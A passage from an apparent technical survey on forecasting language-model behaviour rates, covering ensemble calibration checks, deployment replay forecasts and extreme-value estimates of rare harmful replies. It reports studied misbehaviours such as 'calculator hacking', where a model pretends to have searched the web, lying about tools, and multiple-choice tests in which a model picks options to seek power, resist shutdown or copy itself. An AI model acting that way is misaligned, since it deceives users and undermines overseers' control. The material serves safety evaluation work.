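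The outcome of the puzzle is easy to predict well below this critical size, where the agent nearly always succeeds, and well above it, where the agent nearly always fails. Near the critical size, the success rate may be close to one half, and two runs of the same task could then disagree up to 50% of the time. A horizon averaged over tasks of mixed difficulty could therefore hide a group of tasks whose results are almost unpredictable. Sorting the tasks by success rate before measuring the horizon would reveal them. However, adding another object to the puzzle does not count as a perturbation, because it creates a different task.

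Song and Cai compared each agent's running written description of the puzzle's state with the real state. In 71% to 78% of the failed runs they could compare near the critical size, the description went wrong before the agent attempted an impossible action, and the median gap was two steps. In principle, an observer could have used that gap as a warning, but the comparison requires the true state, which a simulator records but is often unavailable in real use. The study covers only three simulated environments and older models. Its claim that stronger models fail later is also doubtful, since GPT-4o-mini reached a size of 19 and the larger GPT-4o only 16.

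In a later study of how errors grow, published in *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) compared pairs of runs of a similar puzzle and found that the gap between them stopped growing after 7 to 12 steps on average. When each step depended only on the one before, the gap stayed small and an exponential curve fitted best. With longer chains of dependence, the average gap was about 16 times as large, and a power law, in which the gap grows in proportion to some power of time, fitted slightly better.

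Halving the initial error extends the forecast by a fixed number of steps if errors grow exponentially, but multiplies its length if they follow a power law, so a more precise prompt would help much more under a power law. But the evidence for a power law is weak. Its average advantage on the Akaike information criterion, the usual scale for comparing fits, was between 0.1 and 0.6, and statisticians generally regard differences below 2 as negligible. Growth also ends after about ten steps, which leaves few points for telling the curves apart.

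The same study found that agents often recover. In a simulated household, an agent with a wrong belief about its surroundings dropped it at the next opportunity 97% of the time, but it also left correct states 82% of the time. Changing the wording, names, order or format of tasks had little effect on the overall distribution of error sizes in three environments. This suggests that averages over many runs are fairly stable, but rewording could still change which runs fail without changing the distribution.

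Predicting which run will fail is harder. Researchers often measure how well a warning signal does this with the AUROC, the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen failed run than for a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Song and Cai tried to predict failures in a customer-service test from signs of trouble early in the run, and the AUROC was 0.62. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well.

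The early signals in *Last Step Matters* were similarly weak. Halfway through a web-research run, none of the signals, including the agent's stated confidence and token probabilities, had an average AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the run, all were still below 0.70, though stated confidence reached 0.85 at the end. Combining the signals did not improve early prediction.

The researchers attribute this to agents changing direction, which means that their confidence halfway through a run often concerns an idea they later abandon. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. These counts are probably low, because the program that detected the changes looked for phrases such as "try a different approach" and missed about a quarter of the changes that people found. Before the last change, confidence had almost no correlation with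 success (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Someone watching a live run cannot use this directly, because they don't know which change will be the last.

These results do not show whether an ensemble could predict failure earlier. The researchers ran each task eight times but compared the runs only after they had finished, because their measures needed complete answers. An evaluator could instead compare the plans of several runs halfway through and test whether disagreement predicts failure. This signal may also be weak if agents often change direction, but it would measure the variation between runs directly.

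The unit used to state a horizon also matters, because a horizon of 20 turns measured on web tasks cannot be assumed to hold for robots or databases. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They found that robot agents could fail completely on tasks with three consecutive steps, while web agents could handle a similar number.

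Wang and colleagues measure the length of a task by the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. By their count, buying a pair of headphones online takes eight actions, even if an agent uses 50 because it keeps repeating a failed search. Counting only the agent's turns would make the task look longer than it is. Turns are still the practical unit for an outcome horizon, because an observer can count them as they happen. Stating the minimum number of actions as well would help separate the length of the task from the agent's inefficiency.

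## Checking whether the stated uncertainty is right

People who rely on an ensemble want to know how far off its result is likely to be on prompts the evaluator did not try, and evaluators can only find out by testing the model on new prompts. Unlike weather forecasters, who can check each forecast against the weather that follows, evaluators of language models have to choose their test cases, and easy ones can make almost any ensemble look reliable.

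### What to compare the forecast with

Held-out wordings are the easiest outcomes to obtain. The evaluator writes 20 versions of a prompt, builds the ensemble from ten chosen at random, and tests the forecast on the other ten. The ensemble will nearly always pass, because only chance separates the held-out wordings from the members. Statisticians call the behaviour rates of these wordings exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. Among ten members and one held-out wording, each is equally likely to have the highest rate, so, ties aside, the held-out wording will exceed all ten members 1 time in 11, whatever the model does and however odd the wordings are. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, explain that exchangeability also makes the spread match the error on average.

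An ensemble of ten misspelt prompts could predict the effect of an eleventh misspelt prompt very well and still be badly wrong about users who phrase the request differently. Held-out wordings are therefore useful mainly as a control. If the ensemble fails on them, the scoring or arithmetic probably contains a mistake. Results from an ensemble that passes show what to expect from a well-matched ensemble of that size.

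The real test uses prompts from another source, ideally requests from actual users, after someone has checked that the right behaviour is the same as for the original prompt. If no such requests are available, the evaluator can describe the situation to several people and ask them to write the request without seeing the original.

Real prompts can still come from the wrong population. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They counted 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour and compared the rates with those in actual ChatGPT use. In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. But for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about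 tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it poorly represents the situations where those behaviours arise.

Checking forecasts against later deployment is the strictest test because it includes everything that changes after an evaluation, such as the users, the harness and the model version. However, the results arrive after the decision to release the model, and a forecast can be wrong for several reasons at once.

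### Comparing the spread with the error

Let m be the mean rate of an ensemble with n members, s² the variance of the members' rates, and y the rate on a new prompt. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the members, then on average over many behaviours

mean of (y − m)² = (1 + 1/n) × mean of s².

The extra 1/n is there because the ensemble mean is itself an estimate from only n wordings. Leutbecher, in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, recommends this correction for ensembles of about 20 members or fewer. The spread-error ratio is

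√((1 + 1/n) × mean of s²) / √(mean of (y − m)²).

A ratio of 1 means that the spread matches the error, and an ensemble with a lower ratio is underdispersed.

In the ten-wording example, the observed spread was 0.187, so the expected error for a new wording is 0.187 × √1.1, or about 0.196. If this spread is typical of many behaviours the evaluator has tested, and results on real users' prompts differ from the ensemble mean by a root-mean-square error of 0.30, the ratio of expected to actual error is 0.196/0.30, or 0.65. The actual errors are therefore about one and a half times as large as the ensemble implies.

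This comparison assumes that the evaluator ran each user's prompt 20 times, as often as each ensemble member. With K runs of each user's prompt, the expected squared error for a perfectly matched ensemble is

0.0295 + 0.0035 + 0.108/K.

The terms are the true variance between wordings, the error of the ensemble mean, and the sampling noise in the outcome. This gives 0.196 again with 20 runs, but 0.38 with one run. Dividing 0.196 by 0.38 would give a ratio of 0.52 even though nothing is wrong with the ensemble. Meteorologists correct for inaccurate instruments by subtracting the variance of the observation error from the squared error, and evaluators can subtract the sampling noise in the same way.

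A consistent difference between users' prompts and the ensemble can also look like too little spread. If users' prompts produce rates that are 0.15 higher on average than the ensemble's, removing this bias reduces the error from 0.30 to √(0.30² − 0.15²), or 0.26, and raises the ratio to 0.75. The evaluator should report the average signed error separately and correct the forecast for it before deciding whether the ensemble needs more spread.

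One large miss is weak evidence that the stated uncertainty is wrong, because even an ensemble that states its uncertainty correctly sometimes misses badly. If errors are roughly normal, the root-mean-square error from N behaviours has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2N), which is 10% for 50 behaviours. Behaviour rates are often skewed, so the true standard error is probably larger. Resampling whole behaviours estimates it better than resampling individual prompts, because all the prompts for one behaviour share the same ensemble and its mistakes.

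### Rank histograms

The spread-error ratio uses only averages. A rank histogram shows where outcomes fall among the members. The evaluator sorts the members' rates from lowest to highest, finds the position of the new prompt's rate, and counts how often each position occurs over many behaviours. With ten members there are 11 positions:

rank = 1 + number of members with a lower rate.

The rates in the ten-wording example were 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. A new prompt with a rate of 0.40 exceeds nine of them, so it has rank 10. A new prompt with a rate of 0 ties with two members, so the evaluator picks rank 1, 2 or 3 at random.

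If the ensemble is well matched, each rank should occur equally often, or about ten times in 110 behaviours. An underdispersed ensemble produces a U shape, because too many outcomes fall outside the range of the members. If 25 outcomes have rank 1, 25 have rank 11, and the other 60 are spread evenly over the ranks between, the chi-squared statistic is 55, whereas chance alone would give about 10. A hump in the middle indicates too much spread, and a slope indicates bias.

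Even mature weather ensembles often fail this test. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared two ECMWF ensembles, one based on physics and one on machine learning, with wind speeds measured at 9,246 weather stations in the second half of 2025. Both ensembles were strongly underdispersive and had U-shaped histograms, especially in short-range forecasts. An evaluator whose first language model ensemble is too narrow would therefore have a common problem.

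### Scoring probabilities and whole distributions

Often the evaluator has only one reply to each user's prompt, so the outcome is a yes or a no. The Brier score is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. With a forecast of 0.16, the score is 0.71 if the behaviour occurs and 0.03 if it doesn't.

If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecast does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore a proper score, meaning that stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. If the behaviour occurs in 30% of replies to users' prompts, a forecast of 0.16 has an expected score of 0.230, compared with 0.210 for a forecast of 0.30.

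A reliability diagram shows which stated probabilities are too high or too low. The evaluator groups forecasts with similar probabilities and plots how often the behaviour occurred in each group against the group's average forecast. If the forecasts are reliable, the points lie close to the diagonal. The following hypothetical results come from 500 user prompts, each run once.

| Average forecast | Prompts | Prompts where the behaviour occurred | Observed frequency |
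|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 27 | 9% |
| 30% | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| 70% | 60 | 38 | 63% |
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The forecasts are overconfident at both low and high probabilities. Behaviours with a 3% forecast occurred three times as often as stated, which is a serious error if the behaviour is dangerous. This miscalibration barely affects the average Brier score. The score is 0.139 if the forecasts within each group are treated as equal, and replacing each forecast with its group's observed frequency would lower it by only 0.005. Always forecasting the overall rate of 26% would give a worse score of 0.192, so the forecasts are useful despite their poor calibration.

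Part of the overconfidence may come from the size of the ensemble. Dirkson and Buehner note that small ensembles tend to look overconfident in these diagrams even when their members are consistent with the truth. If the diagram for held-out wordings shows the same tilt, the ensemble is probably too small. A tilt that appears only with users' prompts suggests that the wordings were unrepresentative.

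When the outcome is a rate rather than a single yes or no, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can judge the whole ensemble. It measures the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution F and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

For an ensemble with members xᵢ, this equals

mean of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × mean of |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second mean runs over all ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. In the ten-wording example, if a new prompt has a rate of 0.40, the average distance is 0.28, the credit is 0.089, and the CRPS is 0.191. Someone who forecast 0.16 with no uncertainty would score 0.24, because for a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error. The CRPS is also a proper score, so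 adding too much spread makes the expected result worse.

### When most rates are 0 or 1

Rank histograms work badly for behaviours that always or never occur. If all ten members have a rate of 0 and the new prompt does too, all 11 values are tied and the evaluator picks the rank at random, which makes the histogram flat by construction. Suppose that 88 of 110 behaviours are like this and that the outcomes for the other 22 all fall outside the ensemble, half above and half below. The random ranks add about eight cases to every position, so the histogram has 19 cases at each end and eight everywhere else. Its chi-squared statistic is 19.8, just above the usual 5% threshold of 18.3, even though the ensemble missed the outcome in all 22 cases without ties. Always giving ties the lowest rank would be worse, because it would create a false slope.

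Leaving out the tied behaviours does not solve the problem, because it would remove correct forecasts of zero and make the ensemble look worse than it is.

The Brier score and the reliability diagram work better here, applied to single replies and pooled over many behaviours. They need no ranks, and the first row of the diagram shows how often behaviours with forecasts near zero occur. For events too rare to appear in a few hundred replies, the evaluator needs other methods.

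Forecasts of exactly zero cause trouble with logarithmic scores, which charge −ln p when the event happens and are therefore infinite if p is 0. Leutbecher avoids this by converting k members out of n into the probability

(k + 2/3)/(n + 4/3).

If none of an ensemble's ten members shows the behaviour, the forecast is 5.9%. This number comes from a convention for small ensembles, so it is not evidence that the behaviour occurs 5.9% of the time.

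Leutbecher describes a similar problem in short-range weather forecasts, where the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold is often close to 0 or 1. Such forecasts reveal little about whether the ensemble has the right shape. The alternative is to define the event relative to the forecast, for example as a wind speed that exceeds the ensemble mean by more than the mean's typical past error. An evaluator could forecast whether the rate on a user's prompt will exceed the ensemble mean by more than 10 percentage points. This would test the upper part of the ensemble even when the mean is low, though it helps less when every member is at zero.

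### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of behaviour forecasts against deployment. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that showed a misbehaviour as the forecast for the newer model. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes, although the model was already in use by then.

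They scored each forecast with

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N,

where p is the forecast rate and K the number of cases in N real replies. This is a logarithmic score, which is also proper. As a simple alternative, they used the previous model's rate as the forecast. The replays scored better for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but slightly worse on average. They were more useful when behaviour changed. Among the 11 misbehaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays came closer to the new rate for eight.

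The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. By the scoring formula, this error added about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the replays' average score, which was only 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ worse than the simple alternative's. One bad forecast out of 20 therefore determined which method scored better, which is a good reason to publish the score for every behaviour.

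Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. These forecasts used the right prompts, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the test software and the real product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. An ensemble of reworded prompts run in the same test software would have had the same fault, and its spread would not have revealed it.

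Williams and colleagues forecast each rate as a single number without a spread, so their results cannot show whether a stated uncertainty would have been right. But the study shows that an evaluator can commit to behaviour forecasts in advance, score them properly and trace the errors to their causes.

### Widening an ensemble that is too narrow

Multiplying every spread by the same factor would correct the ratio of 0.65 on average, but it would leave a spread of zero at zero. A behaviour that never occurred under any of the ten wordings would still have a forecast with no uncertainty.

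Jewson (2018), in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, describes a regression that avoids this problem. It uses past errors to fit four constants:

forecast mean = α + βm
forecast standard deviation = γ + δs.

The constants α and β correct the ensemble mean, γ adds a fixed amount to every forecast's standard deviation for uncertainty the ensemble misses, and δ sets how much the ensemble's spread affects that standard deviation. If past errors give α = 0, β = 1, γ = 0.17 and δ = 0.7, the corrected standard deviation in the ten-wording example is 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.187, or 0.30, which matches the errors on users' prompts. For a behaviour with no spread, the corrected standard deviation is 0.17.

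The corrected forecast also needs a suitable shape. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.30 puts about 30% of its probability below zero, but behaviour rates can't be negative. Kocsis and Baran cut off the normal distribution at zero for wind speeds. A beta distribution is a natural choice for rates because it is limited to values between 0 and 1 and can put most of its weight near either end.

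This regression needs past forecasts paired with outcomes from real users' prompts. Kocsis and Baran fitted a similar four-constant formula separately for each weather station, using the previous 60 days. The correction made the ensembles much less underdispersive but did not eliminate the problem. When they tried 30 days, the fits became unstable for forecasts more than ten days ahead. By analogy, an evaluator might start with at least 60 behaviours and test the constants on others, though nobody knows how many behaviours are needed for language models.

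The pairs should also come from an unchanged system. Jewson fitted the formula to a year of temperature forecasts for London's Heathrow airport, and the constants differed between the two halves of the year by more than sampling error could explain. The seasons or changes to the forecasting system may have caused the difference. A new model version, harness or way of generating wordings could also make an evaluator's old constants wrong.

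An evaluator who has saved the reworded prompts and the users' prompts can run a new language model on both sets and collect new errors without waiting for new users. This is an advantage over weather forecasting, because weather services can rerun forecasts for past dates with a new model but can't generate new weather to compare them with. Saved prompts will eventually go out of date as people find new uses for the models.

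A simpler correction may work just as well. In Jewson's data, using the ensemble's spread as the uncertainty gave worse forecasts than climatology one and two days ahead. Using a constant uncertainty based on past errors worked much better. Adding the spread to that constant helped slightly on the data used for fitting, but not noticeably on new data. An evaluator should therefore compare the full formula with a version in which δ is zero. If they do equally well on new behaviours, the ensemble's spread adds no useful information beyond past errors.

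### Why a good spread may predict errors poorly

A weak correlation between spread and error does not prove that the spread is wrong. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, pointed out that the correlation need not be high even for a perfect ensemble, one that samples every source of error correctly. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Spread skill correlation* explains that spread estimates only the expected error, not the error in a single case.

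A short calculation shows how weak the correlation can be. Suppose that errors are normally distributed and that their standard deviation always equals the spread exactly. Let v be the standard deviation of the spread across forecasts, divided by its mean. The correlation between the spread and the absolute error is then

0.80v/√(v² + 0.36).

If the spread typically varies by 20% around its mean, the correlation is 0.25. If it varies by 50%, the correlation is 0.51. The correlation can never exceed 0.80, however much the spread varies. This agrees with Whitaker and Loughe's argument that the correlation should be higher where spread varies more from day to day. They also expected spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small.

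For language models, the correlation between spread and error could be misleadingly high. Rare behaviours usually have both a small spread and small errors, so spread and error will rise together across a mixture of rare and common behaviours, even if the spread doesn't help predict the error once the mean rate is known. Comparing behaviours with similar mean rates would remove most of this effect.

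A better check is to sort the forecasts by spread, divide them into groups of equal size, and compare the typical spread with the typical error in each group. Leutbecher used 20 groups for weather forecasts, but an evaluator with 100 behaviours might manage only four or five. Grouping can reveal faults that the overall spread-error ratio hides, because too much spread in some forecasts can offset too little in others. For example, in forecasts one or two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble had too much spread where its spread was large and too little where it was small.

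### When the standard checks mislead

Dirkson and Buehner show that a flat rank histogram and a ratio of 1 can both occur when forecasts are wrong. In one simulation, the forecasts' variance around the long-run average was four times that of the true values. Correlation between the forecasts balanced this error, so both checks gave perfect results. But when the ensemble predicted something unusual, the truth was usually closer to average than most of the members. The reliability diagram revealed the fault, because extreme events occurred much less often than forecast.

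This happened in practice with five-day temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States from Canada's global weather ensemble. Spread and error matched after allowing for bias, but the forecast temperatures varied too much from day to day.

A low ratio can also be a reason to reduce the spread. Dirkson and Buehner discuss another case, in which each member's values have twice the standard deviation of the truth, and the correlation between a member and the truth is 0.9, the same as between two members. If the standard deviation of the truth is 1, the spread is 0.63 and the error of the ensemble mean is 1.00. The ratio is about 0.64, almost the same as in the ten-wording example, and the rank histogram is U-shaped. Adding spread would make both checks look perfect but leave the forecasts too extreme. The right correction is to move every member halfway towards the long-run average,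 which reduces both the spread and the error to 0.32.

Something similar could happen if an evaluator writes blunter prompts than real users do. Blunt requests might produce refusal rates near 0% or 100%, while users' vaguer requests produce rates between 20% and 80%. The ensemble's forecasts would be far off, but pulling its means towards the average over all behaviours would correct them. Jewson's regression can do this because it also corrects the mean, and a β below 1 would indicate that the forecasts were too extreme.

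Dirkson and Buehner propose replacing the usual checks with three comparisons. For an evaluator with results for many behaviours, these would be:

1. The average rate on the evaluator's wordings against the average on users' prompts.
2. The variance across behaviours for a single wording against the variance for a single user prompt.
3. The correlation across behaviours between two wordings against the correlation between a wording and a user prompt.

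A difference in the variances indicates that the ensemble's rates are too extreme or too moderate. If two wordings agree with each other more than either agrees with users' prompts, the ensemble is overconfident. Sampling noise inflates the variances and weakens the correlations, so the evaluator should use equal numbers of runs or correct for the difference. These comparisons come from weather forecasting, and nobody appears to have tried them on language model behaviour. They use only averages, variances and correlations, so a reliability diagram is still worthwhile when the rates are heavily skewed.

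### What paraphrases reveal about wrong answers

In the most relevant experiment on language models, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025, *Mapping from Meaning*) asked whether a model is more likely to be wrong when its answers to a question disagree, and whether paraphrasing the question makes disagreement a better sign of error. They tested GPT-3.5 and the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the first 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

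The researchers fixed the number of answers per question at 6 or 12 and divided them between paraphrases and repeats in different ways. They measured disagreement by representing each answer as a list of numbers and adding up the variances. They used the AUROC to measure how well this disagreement picked out the wrong answers. These are the results for 12 answers on TriviaQA.

| Paraphrases × answers to each | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 chat | Llama 2 base |
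|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.792 | 0.875 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.828 | 0.881 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.825 | 0.881 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

Using several paraphrases was better than repeating one for GPT-3.5 and the chat model, but it hardly helped the base model. With six answers, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.790 with one paraphrase to 0.849 with six. Its gain on Natural Questions was smaller, from 0.692 to 0.720 with 12 answers. Differences between the last few rows are mostly within the variation between repeated experiments, so the results do not identify a single best division. Paraphrasing also helped more than adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system prompt, and it did not reduce accuracy.

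Cox and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by dividing the variance between paraphrases by the total variance. They compared this uncertainty ratio with a baseline of one divided by the number of answers per paraphrase, to allow for sampling noise. With two paraphrases and six answers each, the baseline was 16.7%, and the ratio on TriviaQA was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model. They concluded that the chat model was more sensitive to wording and that training after the base stage may have caused this.

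The size of that difference is doubtful. To avoid dividing by zero, they added a small constant to the variance between paraphrases and twice that constant to the total, so the ratio is exactly 50% when all 12 answers are the same. If they averaged the ratio over questions, as seems likely, every such question would pull the average towards 50% even though the wording had no effect. A chat model that repeats itself more often would then look more sensitive to wording. With six paraphrases and two answers each, the baseline is also 50%, so this distortion should disappear. There the ratios were 52.8% for the base model and 53.5% for the chat model, a much smaller difference.

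The AUROC shows only how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, although Cox and colleagues call it a measure of calibration. Leutbecher points out that this kind of measure is insensitive to reliability. A model that stated 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but could still be badly calibrated. Cox and colleagues also did not forecast how often a model would show a behaviour on new prompts. Their results support using several paraphrases to find answers that are likely to be wrong, at least in these older models, but do not show that the spread across paraphrases matches the error on prompts from real users.

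## Estimating rare and worst-case behaviour

An ensemble can estimate the average behaviour rate well and still miss the wordings that matter most for safety. Suppose 5% of the wordings people use make a model help with a dangerous request, and it always refuses the rest. Ten randomly chosen wordings have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of including none of the dangerous ones. The ensemble's mean and spread will then both be zero, and the evaluator will see no sign of a problem.

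If a fraction q of wordings triggers the behaviour, an evaluator who wants a 95% chance of including at least one of them needs

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

wordings. That makes 59 wordings if q is 5%, 299 if it is 1% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Conversely, ten wordings without a failure rule out only fractions above 26%, at 95% confidence. These figures assume that a dangerous wording works every time. If it works in 10% of runs and the evaluator runs each wording five times, the number needed for q = 5% rises from 59 to 145.

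Very large samples have the same problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

### Rare replies to a single wording

A behaviour can also be rare among a model's replies to a single wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

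Errors by the judge, a language model that scored the replies, could explain some of this. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that this judge makes such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

Sampling 10,000 replies for every wording is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled replies from that, and weighted each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

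estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ | original model)/P(xᵢ | unsafe version).

Here k is the number of replies, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 runs, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful replies, each with a weight of about 1/1,000, while the original would probably produce none. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

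The researchers then had another model write 25 rewordings each for 309 of the requests, without trying to trick the tested models. Rewording often changed the harm rate by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 0.02% to 45%. The highest of 25 estimates is probably high partly by chance, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner.

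### Extrapolating from the highest rates

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest behaviour rate among many thousands of queries from a test of a few hundred. Their method, developed mostly at Anthropic, uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries and measure the behaviour rate p of each, which the researchers call its elicitation probability.
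2. Convert each rate into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as S = i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. For a deployment with n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back to a rate with p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

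The original paper has a sign error in the formula for ψ(n). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line predicts that one query in 100 has a failure rate of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. On this scale, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here a third, for every tenfold increase in queries. The highest forecast rate is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, among 100,000. If the evaluator had run each test query once, the test would probably have shown no failures, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would include one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries.

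The forecast is sensitive to the few points it is based on. If the line gave a rate about three times higher at one query in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to 6.4%. If it gave a rate three times lower, the forecast would fall to 0.3%.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, has a straight tail on this plot. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect a Gumbel, based on how language models improve with more training, and otherwise justify the assumption by how well the forecasts work.

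Measuring the rates takes the most compute. A query that shows no cases in 100 runs has a measured rate of zero, so it has no finite score. In most experiments, the researchers avoided this by calculating the exact probability of one chosen sentence or word, which requires access to the model's token probabilities.

### What the forecasts got right

The first set of tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the same information. Each topic's queries therefore resemble a very large ensemble of wordings, although they differ more than simple rewordings would. The second set of tests used about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown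 or copying itself elsewhere.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest rate among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose rate exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one case when every query runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A behaviour can be likely to occur at least once across many queries even when its probability on each query is tiny. For example, if 100,000 queries each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

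Forecasts of worst-query risk used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the result for 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of aggregate risk used 1,000 queries to predict the result for up to 500,000. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

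| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The error of 50 overstates the practical problem, because many of the exact sentences had tiny probabilities, and mistaking 10⁻²⁰ for 10⁻¹⁸ has no practical consequence. Across all settings, 72% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk, and the share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution, so they erred more often on the side of caution.

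In a smaller test that came closer to real harm, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though they extended to only 10,000 queries. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest rate rose from below 50% in testing to above 50% in deployment.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 for forecasts of misaligned choices, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. These averages include questions on which some system prompt had already made the bad option more likely than not during testing. On the remaining questions, where a forecast is needed, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was much smaller.

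Each forecast is also a single number with no stated uncertainty. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the error on the logarithmic scale, so a large part of the error comes from which queries are in the test. An evaluator could resample the test queries, repeat the fit and report the range of results. This would show how much the forecast varies with the choice of queries, but not whether the line stays straight beyond the sample.

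### Later tests and changing users

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on their 7,725 reworded requests. They used a random sample of 30% to predict the chance that the highest harm rate among the rest would exceed various thresholds, and the predictions matched the results well. This was an easy test, because the rest was only about twice the size of the sample and nearly every original request had rewordings in both. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already sampled more than forecasts for new requests.

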